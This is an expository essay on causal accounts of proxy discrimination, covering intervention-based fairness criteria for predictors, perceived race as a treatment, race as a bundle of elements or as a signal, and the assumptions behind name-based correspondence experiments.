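The two graphs would normally produce different patterns of statistical independence, and the data match only because of an exact numerical coincidence. Analysts often rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, and data can then sometimes show which graph is correct. Kilbertus and colleagues respond that these coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors, since a designer may tune a model until two influences cancel, as their own correction deliberately does.

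### Removing the influence of a proxy

Leaving the proxy out is sometimes enough. Kilbertus and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that a predictor that does not use the proxy passes the test if no directed path leads from the proxy to any feature the predictor does use. The first employer meets this condition because names do not affect degrees.

The condition fails if firms have given internships more readily to students with men's names. Names then indirectly affect the predictions of a model that uses work experience, even if the name is not an input. The designer could drop work experience too, but would lose everything else it reveals about applicants. Alternatively, the designer could include the name as an input and use it to subtract the name's influence on experience.

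For a numerical example, let A be +1 for men and −1 for women, with equal numbers of each. P measures how masculine a name sounds, and X is a score for work experience:

P = A + N_P
X = 2A + 3P + N_X

The noise terms have mean zero and are independent of each other and of gender, and N_P has variance 1. Men have more experience partly because of their names and partly for other reasons. The predictor is R = λP + μX, and the designer chooses λ and μ. The procedure has four steps.

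1. Intervene on the proxy by replacing its equation with P = p. Experience is then X = 2A + 3p + N_X.
2. Substitute the equations into the predictor until it contains only p and variables that have no causes in the graph. This gives R = (λ + 3μ)p + μ(2A + N_X).
3. Require the distribution of R to be the same for every p. This is true only if λ + 3μ = 0, so λ must equal −3μ and the predictor becomes R = μ(X − 3P).
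4. Choose the remaining number, μ, to make the predictor as accurate as possible on the training data.

X − 3P is the experience a person would have had with a neutral name (P = 0). The table compares it with three other predictors, taking μ = 1.

| Predictor | Effect of do(P) per unit | Men's mean score minus women's | Effect of P per unit with X held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 10 | 0 |
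| X − 3P | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| X − 4P | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| X − 5P | −2 | 0 | −5 |

Leaving out the name gives the first predictor, which fails the test. The second passes, although men still score 4 points higher on average because gender also affects experience in ways that don't involve names. The last predictor's scores are statistically independent of gender, so it satisfies demographic parity, but it fails the test because making a name one unit more masculine would lower a person's score by 2 points.

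An analyst would get the third predictor, X − 4P, by "regressing out" the proxy, a common way to clean data. The slope in a linear regression of X on P is their covariance divided by the variance of P. The covariance is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 and the variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 4. This is 1 more than the name's own effect on experience, which is 3, because people with more masculine names are more often men. Each additional unit of P goes with an increase of half a unit in A on average, and each unit of A adds 2 to experience regardless of the name.

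Subtracting 4P therefore overcorrects. Among men, someone with P = −1 would score 2 points more on average than someone with P = 1, purely because of the name. The same is true among women.

If the data include gender, regressing experience X on both name P and gender A gives the right coefficient, 3. The designer therefore needs data on gender to calculate the correction, even though the finished model does not use gender as an input. Regressing X on P alone would be right if gender affected experience only through names, because gender would then not confound the relation between the two. If the data omit other common causes of name and experience, even a regression that includes gender can give the wrong coefficient.

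Kilbertus and colleagues generalize the linear example. Whenever each unit of the proxy P adds a fixed amount to the features X, any predictor that is a function of X − E[X | do(P)] passes the test. E[X | do(P)] is the average X would have if everyone's proxy were set to a given value. It generally differs from E[X | P], the average among people who actually have that value.

The method can fail when the relations between variables are more complicated. If the proxy's influence multiplies everything else by a nonzero factor, the model can divide by that factor. But if the proxy enters through a term like sin(e^(X₁P)), Kilbertus and colleagues see no clear way to remove its influence by giving the model P as a separate input. They call a model expressible when the available family of predictors allows the proxy's influence to be separated and removed. They did not test the procedure on real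 data, so their 2017 paper gives no evidence of how much it reduces accuracy in practice.

### Two applicants with the same experience

Awkwardly, the corrected predictor treats applicants with the same experience score differently if their names have different values of P. Suppose two applicants both have an experience score of 6, but one has a name with P = 1 and the other has a name with P = −1. The uncorrected predictor gives both of them 6, while the corrected one gives them 3 and 9, respectively.

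Kilbertus and colleagues define an individual version of their criterion that compares people with the same features:

P(R | do(P = p), X = x) = P(R | do(P = p′), X = x) for all x, p and p′.

R = X passes the individual version and fails the main one, while R = X − 3P does the reverse. No useful linear predictor passes both in this example. The individual version requires λ = 0 and the main one requires λ = −3μ, so μ would also be zero and everyone would get the same score.

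Despite its name, the individual version compares people who have equal experience but may differ in traits that nobody recorded. A different criterion, counterfactual fairness, compares a person's outcome with what would have happened to that same person.

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) finds the same disagreement between the main criterion and an earlier one from Anupam Datta and colleagues, under which an input has influence if changing it changes the output while all other inputs stay fixed. If a model computes P + X₁ and X₁ always equals −P, the proxy P has influence in Datta's sense but no total effect. The reverse is true if the model reads only X₁ and X₁ always equals P.

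*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic case. A model that selects software engineers gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject. Students of software engineering start programming earlier, so changing someone's subject would change their experience and hence their score. By the main criterion, the model could discriminate by subject even though it hardly uses that input.

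Which version to use depends on the complaint. Correspondence experiments change the name on a finished résumé, leaving the qualifications unchanged, so they test something close to the individual version. They would flag X − 3P for treating otherwise identical résumés differently. That objection is reasonable if applicants with the same present qualifications are entitled to equal treatment. But if earlier employers gave some people more experience because of their names, a model that rewards experience passes on that advantage, and only the main criterion detects it.

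The correction may also be hard to defend in law. Hellman (2025) argues in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that calling a trait a proxy for race or sex means we should judge its use as we would judge the use of race or sex itself. If so, a model that deliberately lowers scores for masculine names needs the same kind of justification as one that deliberately lowers scores for men. The designer could reply that the model uses the name only to reverse an earlier advantage, but that is still a use of the name.

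### Correcting unresolved discrimination

Removing unresolved discrimination is harder, because the model may need to read the protected attribute itself. Take the same equations but replace the name with a resolving variable E, say an engineering qualification:

E = A + N_E
X = 2A + 3E + N_X
R = λE + μX

We want to keep the influence of gender through E and remove the rest. To isolate the rest, Kilbertus and colleagues replace E with a random draw from its population distribution, which cuts its link with gender. The predictor becomes (λ + 3μ)E + μ(2A + N_X), which still depends on gender through the term 2μA.

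A model that takes only E and X as input cannot, in general, cancel this term without setting μ to zero. It would then ignore experience, including the part that comes from the engineering qualification, which we had decided to accept. A model that also takes gender as input can use X − 2A, which equals 3E + N_X. Men average 6 points more than women on this adjusted measure, entirely because of the qualification, compared with 10 points more on X alone.

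American lenders that may not record applicants' race would therefore lack the variable they needed to remove only the unacceptable part of its influence.

### Relying on a graph

Both corrections depend on the accuracy of the causal graph and its equations. If the true effect of the name on experience is 3 and an analyst estimates it as 3.5, the "corrected" predictor X − 3.5P will penalize masculine names by half a point per unit of P. If the analyst repeats the test with the same mistaken equations, the predictor will appear to pass.

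An unrecorded common cause could easily produce such an error. Parents' income might affect both the names they choose and the internships their children get. Kilbertus developed tools to calculate how unfair a supposedly fair model could become with unrecorded common causes of up to a given strength, and tried them on two real data sets. The results depend on the strength the analyst considers plausible, but they at least show how large an error would have to be to matter.

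An experiment can replace part of the causal graph. Changing the name in a model's input requires no graph, but it tests only the individual version of the criterion. The main criterion also requires knowing how names affect experience, and learning that by experiment would require varying people's names before they gained their experience.

### Must a proxy be an effect of the attribute?

Kilbertus and colleagues count only variables downstream of the attribute as proxies. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, object that many proxies are not downstream of it. For example, the religion of a person's parents predicts the person's own religion but is a cause of it, not an effect. In Tschantz's example, neither variable causes the other. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might prefer applicants willing to gather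 shopping carts, because good health makes people both willing to do this work and cheaper to insure.

Chockler and Halpern are more worried about a bank whose AI system learns from social media which religious holidays applicants celebrate. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but in the bank's model the holidays are a separate input, and changing an applicant's recorded religion doesn't change them. The bank's staff may not know that the system uses this information.

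These cases show that the definition of a proxy is too narrow, but the intervention does not depend on that definition. We can ask what would happen to R under do(P = p) whether or not P is an effect of A, though the answer may mean something different if P is not. Setting the parents' religion would also change the child's religion and everything that follows from it, so the result would include effects of the attribute itself. In the bank's case, we could use a graph of the world instead of the bank's model if we knew about the connection. Designers often won't know about it, especially if several inputs reveal the attribute only in combination.

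Chockler and Halpern therefore propose that a regulator look for proxies statistically. The bank lists its inputs, and the regulator decides which ones, such as salary, to allow despite their correlation with a protected attribute. The remaining inputs must add almost no information about the attribute beyond what the allowed ones provide. Checking each input on its own is not enough. For example, pet ownership could be equally common among women and men but be correlated with a high salary only among men. It would then reveal gender only in combination with salary.

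The regulator must also know how the bank calculates each input. A bank allowed to use salaries could secretly replace the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, turning 87,325 into 87,320 or 87,321. Its model could then base decisions entirely on gender while appearing to use only salary.

Once these checks are done, Chockler and Halpern call the system fair if changing the protected attributes never changes a decision while the allowed inputs stay fixed. They require each applicant's decision to stay the same, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues require only that the distribution of decisions stay the same. Checking every possible applicant may be infeasible, since a thousand yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but a regulator can check the people who actually apply.

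Surprisingly, under their definition, allowing one more variable can make a fair system unfair. Suppose that women always have low salaries and low impulsivity, men always have high salaries and high impulsivity, and a bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so gender makes no difference. But if the regulator allows salary, and therefore holds it fixed, changing a woman's recorded gender leaves her salary low but makes her impulsivity high, and the bank turns her down. As with X − 3P, the two influences cancel until one of them is held fixed.

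### Choosing what counts as a proxy

A purely statistical definition of a proxy is too broad, whereas a causal one can be too narrow. Tschantz points out that almost any two interesting variables are at least weakly correlated. A genetic test for the sickle-cell trait is correlated with race, but it would be odd to accuse doctors of proxy discrimination for using it to predict sickle-cell disease. Tschantz therefore distinguishes a proxy's capacity (how well it can stand in for the attribute) from its use (whether it affects the prediction). Weerts and colleagues adopt this distinction for European Union law, under which a decision can be directly discriminatory if it relies on a criterion inextricably linked to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. This classification matters because direct discrimination is usually unlawful there whatever the justification.

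Capacity and use do not settle every case, and Hellman shows that the main proposals for a further condition disagree. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count a trait as a proxy if it is useful for prediction only because it correlates with the protected attribute. This definition covers an insurer that is barred from using genetic information but learns that someone belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. It does not cover a bank that uses zip codes, because zip codes also predict repayment through wealth and income.

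Under another proposal, a trait is a proxy if past discrimination explains its correlation with the attribute. Zip codes qualify because of racial segregation, but the support group probably doesn't, since people would join it even in a perfectly just society. Hellman finds a third view in American constitutional law, that a trait is a proxy only if someone uses it in order to select people with the attribute. The US Attorney General took a similar view in July 2025 guidance, which warned universities and other recipients of federal money that criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting are unlawful if they are intended to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

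Hellman concludes that we cannot choose among these accounts without first deciding what discrimination is and why the law protects certain attributes. Tschantz finds no combination of conditions that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and doubts that anyone can eliminate it as such. A definition narrow enough to enforce would leave out much of what people mean by the term, while a broad one would rule out nearly all classification.

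## Whose effect is measured when a proxy is changed?

An intervention on a proxy shows how the proxy affects a decision, but someone who complains of discrimination wants to know how her race or gender affected it. Suppose an employer calls back fewer applicants when an experimenter replaces names common among white Americans with names common among Black Americans. The names clearly affected the callbacks, but it is less clear whether race did, because the experimenter didn't change anyone's race.

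The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin would say that the experiment measures the effect of the employer's perception of race. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a bundle of elements that includes a person's name. Weinberger treats the name as a signal and argues that the experiment measures the effect of race itself, which reaches the employer through that signal.

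### Perceived race as the treatment

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study the effects of how others perceive a person's traits rather than those of the traits themselves. On this account, the effect of gender on a woman's salary is the difference between what she earns and what she would have earned if her employer had perceived her as a man.

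Treating perceived race or gender as the cause avoids two of the problems with treating race or gender itself as the cause. Perceptions can change, and they need not begin at birth, so many of a person's traits come before them. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains why this timing matters. The potential-outcomes approach requires us to imagine a different treatment without changing the past. We can't do this when we ask how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected the number of people riding the Washington Metro, because earlier events would also have had to be different. But we can easily imagine an employer opening the same application with a different name on it.

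Greiner and Rubin date the treatment to the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race or sex. *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal* (Greiner, 2010) uses this timing to classify the other variables. Variables that the perception cannot have affected are covariates, and analysts should compare men and women with similar values of them. Variables that the perception may have affected are intermediate outcomes. Adjusting for these can hide discrimination, as adjusting for rank did in the pay example.

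For example, an applicant's years of education are a covariate if she finished school before the firm learned that she was a woman. The value the firm places on those years is an intermediate outcome, because the firm may value the same education more highly in a man. A supervisor's rating of her work may also depend on her perceived gender.

### Prosecutors, juries and the death penalty

Greiner and Rubin illustrate their approach with studies of race in death-penalty cases. In *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner (2007) reanalyzes data from one of the most famous, the Baldus study of capital punishment in Georgia. That study found that defendants charged with killing a white person were more likely to receive a death sentence than those charged with killing a Black person.

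A prosecutor decides whether to seek the death penalty before a jury decides whether to impose it, so the date of treatment depends on whose conduct we are studying. Take an invented example with 100 murders of white victims and 100 of Black victims, of which 40 in each group were especially brutal:

| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Murders | 100 (40 brutal) | 100 (40 brutal) |
| Prosecutor seeks death | 80 (40 brutal) | 40 (all brutal) |
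| Jury imposes death | 30 (20 brutal) | 20 (all brutal) |

In a study of the prosecutor, treatment occurs when the prosecutor learns the victim's race, and the outcome is whether the prosecutor seeks the death penalty. The prosecutor seeks it in 80% of cases with white victims and 40% of cases with Black victims. An analyst who looked only at cases that reached a jury would miss this difference.

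In a study of the jury, the prosecutor's decision comes before treatment. Juries impose death in 37.5% of the cases they hear with white victims and 50% of those with Black victims, but only because the prosecutor brings them less brutal cases when the victim is white. In brutal cases, they impose death half the time whatever the victim's race. These juries do not discriminate, although killing a white person still leads to a death sentence more often than killing a Black person.

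The same piece of evidence can be a covariate in one study and an intermediate outcome in another. The prosecutor's description of a murder as unusually cruel may depend on how they perceive the victim's race, so a study of the prosecutor should not adjust for it. A study of the jury can adjust for it, because the jurors' perceptions did not affect what the prosecutor wrote.

Researchers can also change what jurors perceive. Mona Lynch and Craig Haney showed participants one of four videos of a simulated capital trial, which differed only in the race of the defendant and the victim. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Racial Bias Among Jurors in Death Penalty Cases*, participants were more likely to choose a death sentence when the defendant was Black, particularly when the victim was white.

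Timing can cause problems even in a randomized experiment. Some researchers e-mail legislators under Black or white names and mention the sender's political party so that legislators do not have to guess it from the name. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* points out that all the legislators can see the name, but only those who open the e-mail can see the party. Any legislators who ignore the e-mail because of the name never see the party, so it is not held constant for them. The effect of race with party held constant is therefore defined only for legislators who can see both.

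### Responsibility for the past

Measuring effects only from the decision-maker's first perception of the protected attribute involves a moral judgment. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, says this approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened earlier. The law usually doesn't hold an employer responsible for discrimination that applicants suffered at school, so a study of hiring can take their education as given. In the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues, the study treats education as a resolving variable.

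Greiner contrasts this with a university that gives women's sports teams less money because its female students are less interested in sports. Even if they are less interested, stereotypes probably shaped their interests, and we may want the university to counteract those stereotypes. In that case, we should not adjust for interest in sports, even though it developed before the students arrived.

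The approach also requires a specific decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, thinks it works for a capital jury or a firm facing a lawsuit, but not for "the public" or all employers in the United States. If everyone's perceptions changed, there would be no single moment of treatment, and the alternative would be hard to imagine. Greiner therefore thinks rigorous causal inference is not possible for the effect of gender on salaries nationwide or the effect of a candidate's race on an election. A correspondence experiment can still include thousands of employers, because each has its own moment of first perception and researchers can average the effects.

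### Race as a bundle of elements

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) divides race into elements. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) quotes a Vox passage that gives skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but some elements can change during a person's life. Focusing on one of these also makes it easier to separate what came before it from what came after.

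Sen and Wasow describe two research designs. One exposes people to a racial cue and observes how they respond, as in experiments with names on résumés. The other compares people within a racial group who differ in some element of race, such as skin tone.

In *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone*, Abramitzky, Conway and colleagues use the second design to study African Americans in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Census takers classified some children as "Black" and others as "Mulatto", and the children they perceived as darker went on to have much less education and income. Family background could explain this, so the researchers compared siblings of the same gender whom census takers had classified differently, in 36,329 families. This removes the effects of anything the siblings shared, but it cannot rule out other differences between them.

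Another study compared Black defendants in capital cases by how stereotypically Black they looked. Among those accused of killing white people, defendants who looked more stereotypically Black were more likely to be sentenced to death. The Association for Psychological Science's *Physical Traits Affect Death Sentence Decisions* reports no such association among those accused of killing Black people.

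Such comparisons do not show how Black defendants would have fared if they had been white. Skin tone may also matter more in some places than in others. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) cites research finding that in Haiti, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial and ethnic categories do, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

### Is a name part of race?

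Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow do not say which elements belong in the bundle or how they relate to race as a whole. Their account therefore cannot explain why experimenters choose the names they do. A name is useful because employers can infer something about an applicant's race from it, and in Weinberger's view that makes it a proxy for race rather than a part of it.

In their 2025 lecture slides, Wasow and Sen offer a partial answer, which is to study traits that help constitute race, are closely correlated with it and can change. For example, about 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black, and 98% of people named Yoder are white.

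Correlation with race isn't enough to make a name a suitable proxy. When the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan chose first names for a résumé experiment, they checked birth certificates and surveyed people about which race they associated with each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way. This choice makes sense if the name is meant to change what employers believe about an applicant's race, but it would be strange if the name mattered simply as a part of race.

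Pepinsky (2014) endorses the general approach but raises a similar worry in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*. He suspects that researchers change the conditions under which people encounter and understand race, not race itself or its elements. This seems right for experiments with cues.

These objections have less force against comparisons within a group. In a study of African American siblings with different skin tones, skin tone does not reveal who is African American, since all of them are. The study can measure the effect of skin tone whether or not we call skin tone a part of race.

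*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* tries to supply the missing relation between race and its elements. It treats race as a high-level summary of lower-level features and requires researchers to state exactly how race corresponds to those features. Race itself can then be a cause in the model, and anyone who disagrees about what constitutes race can challenge that correspondence. Researchers who choose different correspondences may reach different conclusions about when discrimination occurs.

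### The name as a signal

Weinberger's own account has three variables: a category C (such as race), a signal S (such as a name), and an outcome Y (such as a callback). Outside the experiment, people in category c have signal s and people in category c′ have signal s′. The experimenter changes the signal from s to s′, the value it would have had if the category had been c′. If callbacks change as a result, Weinberger concludes that race affects callbacks.

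If race can influence the decision only through the signal, changing the signal measures the total effect of race. If race also affects qualifications, changing the signal measures only the part of the effect that goes through the signal.

An ideal intervention on a variable removes all the arrows into it, so names that an experimenter assigns at random carry no information about race. Yet employers treat names as signals of race only because names normally carry that information. The intervention therefore seems to remove the association between name and race that is the reason for changing names.

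Weinberger explains the solution with an example from the art market. Suppose we want to know whether buyers pay more for a painting because it is authentic. We cannot turn a forgery into an original, but we can list a genuine painting as a forgery and see how much less people offer. The false listing does not track authenticity in the experiment, but buyers still respond to it because listings are usually reliable, and the experiment shows how they would treat an actual forgery.

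A randomly assigned name is unrelated to the applicant's race, and in a correspondence experiment the applicant is fictitious. The employer doesn't know this and reads the name as usual. Researchers use the link between names and race outside the experiment to choose which names to compare and to interpret the result. We can still write the intervention as do(P = p) and calculate its effect in the normal way.

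The painting also illustrates Weinberger's claim that a social category is more than its signals. Society decides that originals are worth more than nearly identical forgeries, but buyers who pay for an original want one that really is authentic. In the same way, people treat race as a status that exists apart from the name or appearance they use to detect it. Weinberger acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since it is usually much clearer who painted a picture than who belongs to a race.

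### When the signal is imperfect

Weinberger's category and the employer's perception can have effects of different sizes. At the second employer in the hiring example, having a woman's name lowers the average applicant's chances by 15 percentage points. If the employer always perceives applicants as the gender their names suggest, being perceived as a woman lowers their chances by the same amount.

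However, only 90% of the women have a woman's name, as do 10% of the men. Being a woman therefore raises the chance of having a woman's name by 80 percentage points, and the average effect of gender through the name is 0.8 × 15 = 12 points. Greiner and Rubin's approach gives the 15-point figure. The 12-point figure is closer to what Weinberger is looking for, and the two would be equal if all of the women and none of the men had a woman's name.

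One advantage of Weinberger's account is that experimenters can in principle measure the same effect with different signals. They could change a name or a photograph, provided that the signal they change carries all of race's influence on the decision except any influence through qualifications.

An experimenter may not need to change a signal. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops during the day and at night, assuming that police cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity during the day would then be evidence that police take race into account. Weinberger describes darkness as blocking the signal and says it would be hard to identify the variable being manipulated. But Greiner and Rubin could reply that the variable is the officer's perception of race before the stop.

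### Objections to the perception account

Weinberger agrees with Greiner and Rubin that employers respond to the race they think an applicant has. His first objection is that their account requires irrelevant details. In an earlier draft, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (Weinberger, 2021), he asks what it means to manipulate a mental state and what happens if several people make the decision. We can interpret a gap in callbacks without knowing how many people were on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the name.

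This isn't a serious problem for Greiner, who allows the decision-maker to be an institution, such as a firm or a jury, so we can date the treatment to when the application reaches the firm. The exact moment matters only in some studies, such as the one using e-mails to legislators.

The question about mental states is harder to dismiss. Experimenters change a name, which changes the employer's perception of race only if the employer notices the name and interprets it as intended. Greiner concedes that names may signal something besides race. To attribute the result to perceived race, researchers must therefore assume that nothing else about the name affected the decision. Weinberger's account needs much the same assumption, since a name that suggests poverty as well as race would not isolate the effect of race either.

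His other objection is that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. In the graph at the start, gender affects both the name and the applicant's qualifications. If we replaced gender with the employer's perception of it, the graph would imply that this perception affected qualifications the applicant earned years before the employer had heard of her.

Weinberger is right about this, but the graph can include both variables, with an arrow from gender to qualifications and a separate path from gender through the name to the employer's perception. The earlier discrimination may also have depended on perceptions, but those of teachers or other employers. Greiner and Rubin need only the last part of this graph to study one employer, while a study of how gender shaped the applicant's whole career would also need the rest.

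### A white applicant mistaken for Black

The accounts differ most clearly over a white applicant whom an employer rejects because the employer wrongly believes the applicant is Black. For Greiner and Rubin, the mistake makes no difference, because the effect of the employer's perception is the difference between this decision and the one the employer would have made after perceiving the applicant as white. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, also defines discrimination as acting on a person's perceived social identity.

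Sen and Wasow's account also implies an effect, in this case of exposure to a racial cue. The applicant might be white, as roughly 5% of people called Washington are. The account leaves open whether to call this racial discrimination, because it does not specify how many elements of the bundle a person must have to count as Black.

Weinberger defends a model in which the perception must be accurate. On that view, the employer did not racially discriminate against the white applicant, a consequence he admits may be controversial. He does not deny that people suffer from such mistakes, but he argues that perceptions of race are usually accurate and that this accuracy is important to how discrimination works in a society, so a model of discrimination can leave out the exceptions.

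That may be reasonable in a study of how a society treats a racial group, but it is a poor way to judge an individual employer. According to Wasow and Sen's figures, about 75% of people with the surname Jefferson are Black and 19% are white. Suppose an employer rejects 100 applicants called Jefferson because he assumes they are all Black. Weinberger's model would count about 75 cases of racial discrimination and exclude the 19 or so white applicants, whom the employer rejected for the same reason.

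The painting example supports the same conclusion. The owner of a genuine painting loses money if a dealer wrongly lists it as a forgery, and the fact that the listing is false does not reduce the loss. Weinberger could drop the accuracy requirement for individual complaints and keep the rest of the account. Names would still need to track race well enough for employers to treat them as signals, but a particular applicant's name would not have to indicate that applicant's race correctly.

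## What must be true for a proxy to stand in for the attribute?

Weinberger's account of experiments on names assumes that employers respond to a name only because of what it indicates about the applicant's race, and so does Greiner and Rubin's account. This is one of six assumptions researchers make when they change a proxy to learn about a protected attribute. The table gives each assumption, what goes wrong if it is false, and how to check it.

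| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **First stage:** the signal changes what decision-makers believe about the attribute | Employers who discriminate may treat both applications alike | Ask similar people which group they think the applicant belongs to |
| **Exclusion:** the signal affects the decision in no other way | The gap includes reactions to something else, such as perceived class | Ask what else people infer from the signal, and compare several signals |
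| **Coverage:** the signal carries all of the causal path in question | The experiment misses part of the effect | List the other ways a decision-maker could learn the attribute |
| **Believability:** the altered case remains believable | Decision-makers ignore the signal or suspect a test | Ask people how realistic each case seems |
| **Justified controls:** there is good reason to hold the other variables fixed | The comparison hides some discrimination or counts legitimate differences as discrimination | Give a moral or legal argument, and show how the result changes without each control |
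| **No unmeasured confounding**, if nobody randomized the proxy | People with different proxies also differ in other ways that affect the decision | Record likely common causes, and calculate how strong a missing one would have to be |

### Perceived race as a function

Rose offers a model that makes the first-stage and exclusion assumptions precise. A decision-maker observes a set of characteristics, X. For a judge deciding on bail, X might include the defendant's skin colour, clothes and criminal record, and what the defence lawyer says. The race function r(X) turns all this into a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the judge perceives the defendant as entirely white and 1 as entirely Black. (This r has nothing to do with the predictor R.)

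The judge then chooses an action, and Y(r, X) is the action she would choose given perceived race r and characteristics X. She discriminates if Y(r, X) differs from Y(r′, X) for some r and r′. Rose counts this as discrimination whether the judge is prejudiced or uses perceived race to guess something she cannot see, such as whether the defendant will commit another crime.

Perceived race depends on a person's characteristics, so to change it we have to change at least one of them, and that characteristic may matter to the decision for other reasons. Rose cites an experiment in which people were more likely to categorize the same face as white when it was shown with a suit and tie than with a janitor's overalls. An employer who prefers the applicant in the suit may be responding to perceived race or to the suit itself.

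Researchers therefore need what Rose calls a racial instrument. This is a variable Z for which

r(Z, X) ≠ r(Z′, X) and Y(r, Z) = Y(r, Z′).

Changing the proxy Z must change perceived race when the other characteristics stay the same (the first stage). Changing Z must also not change the decision when perceived race stays the same (exclusion). The suit meets the first condition but probably not the second. A name on a résumé is more likely to meet both.

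Whether a proxy must satisfy exclusion is partly a moral judgment. Rose thinks it would be unreasonable to treat a preference for lighter skin as anything other than racial discrimination, so nobody needs to show that skin colour affects decisions only through a racial category. Names are more controversial. Exclusion fails if an employer dislikes the sound of a name regardless of the race it suggests. But Rose cites legal scholars who argue that rejecting people for racially distinctive names violates the Civil Rights Act whatever race the applicants identify as. If they are right, a gap in callbacks between such names may show unlawful discrimination even if exclusion fails.

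### From a gap in callbacks to the effect of perceived race

Suppose that changing a white name to a Black one raises perceived group membership by 0.60 on Rose's scale, say from 0.20 to 0.80, and lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points. The names have moved employers only part of the way along the scale. To estimate the effect of a full shift in perception, from 0 to 1, we divide the gap in callbacks by the first stage:

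3 ÷ 0.60 = 5 percentage points.

Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. A researcher needs the division to estimate how much employers discriminate, but not to find out whether they do, because any gap in callbacks shows discrimination if exclusion holds.

If the names also convey social class, and 1.2 of the 3 points are a reaction to class alone, then only 1.8 points come from perceived race. A full shift in perceived race would then lower callbacks by 1.8 ÷ 0.60 = 3 points, not 5.

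The first stage also matters when we compare experiments. Another pair of names might have a first stage of only 0.30. If exclusion holds and the effect of a full shift is 5 points, this pair will produce a gap of 1.5 points. Someone who compared that with the 3-point gap from the first pair might conclude that employers discriminated half as much in the second experiment, when only the names were different. If the second pair had produced a 3-point gap, it would imply an effect of 10 points.

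Failures of exclusion do more damage when the first stage is weak. In this example, the true effect of perceived race is 3 points and both pairs of names convey the same difference in class:

| | Stronger pair | Weaker pair |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gap due to perceived race | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Gap due to perceived class | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Gap that researchers observe | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
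| Observed gap ÷ first stage | 5 points | 7 points |

Both estimates are too high, and the weaker pair's estimate is further off even though its gap is smaller. Researchers would not know the true effect, but they could tell from the disagreement between 5 and 7 that something was wrong. If both pairs had given the same wrong estimate, the comparison would not have revealed the error.

Such a disagreement could also arise because the effect of perceived race is not constant. The ratio assumes that the effect is the same for each step along the scale and for every employer. But a first stage of 0.60 could mean that 60% of employers change their minds completely about the applicant's race, while the other 40% never notice the name. In that case, the 5 points are the average effect among the 60%. If the other 40% would not discriminate even if they noticed the name, the average effect among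 all employers is 3 points. If they would penalize Black applicants by 10 points, the average is 7 points.

Researchers usually measure the first stage by surveying people other than the employers in the experiment. Those people may pay more attention to the name than a busy recruiter does, or may perceive race differently. In a 2010 poll that Rose mentions, more than half of Black respondents but less than a quarter of white respondents saw Barack Obama as Black. If the survey gives a first stage of 0.60 but the true figure among employers is 0.30, the researchers will divide the 3-point gap by 0.60 and report an effect of 5 points, when the correct estimate is 10.

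### What else people infer from a signal

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, study exclusion in surveys that describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. Their condition, information equivalence, is that the varied detail leaves each respondent's beliefs about the background of the situation unchanged:

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent,

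where Z is the version of the text and B stands for background beliefs. Randomization does not guarantee this. It makes the people who read each version alike on average, but they may still draw different conclusions from what they read.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support an attack on it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also asked them about ten background features of the country, such as wealth, religion and region. If the condition held, the answers would be the same for both versions, so these questions served as placebo tests. The researchers asked what the country had been like ten years earlier so that respondents would be less likely to treat these features as results of democracy.

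In the basic version, average beliefs differed on all ten features. People who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Any difference in support for an attack could therefore reflect these beliefs as well as the country's system of government. Telling respondents that the situation was general did little to reduce these differences. Specifying the country's alliances, trade and military strength made beliefs about these and closely related features more similar, but large differences in beliefs about region, religion and wealth remained.

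The most effective version made the country's system of government depend on chance. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one ending the president survives and the country remains a democracy, and in the other the president dies and the army takes over. Respondents then had much less reason to infer anything else about the country from its system of government, and their background beliefs were far more alike across the two endings.

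Chance does not always solve the problem, however. In another experiment, respondents read that their employer allocated free childcare by lottery and that they had or had not won a place. Winners and losers still drew somewhat different conclusions about the firm, possibly because winners assumed it offered many places and losers assumed it offered few.

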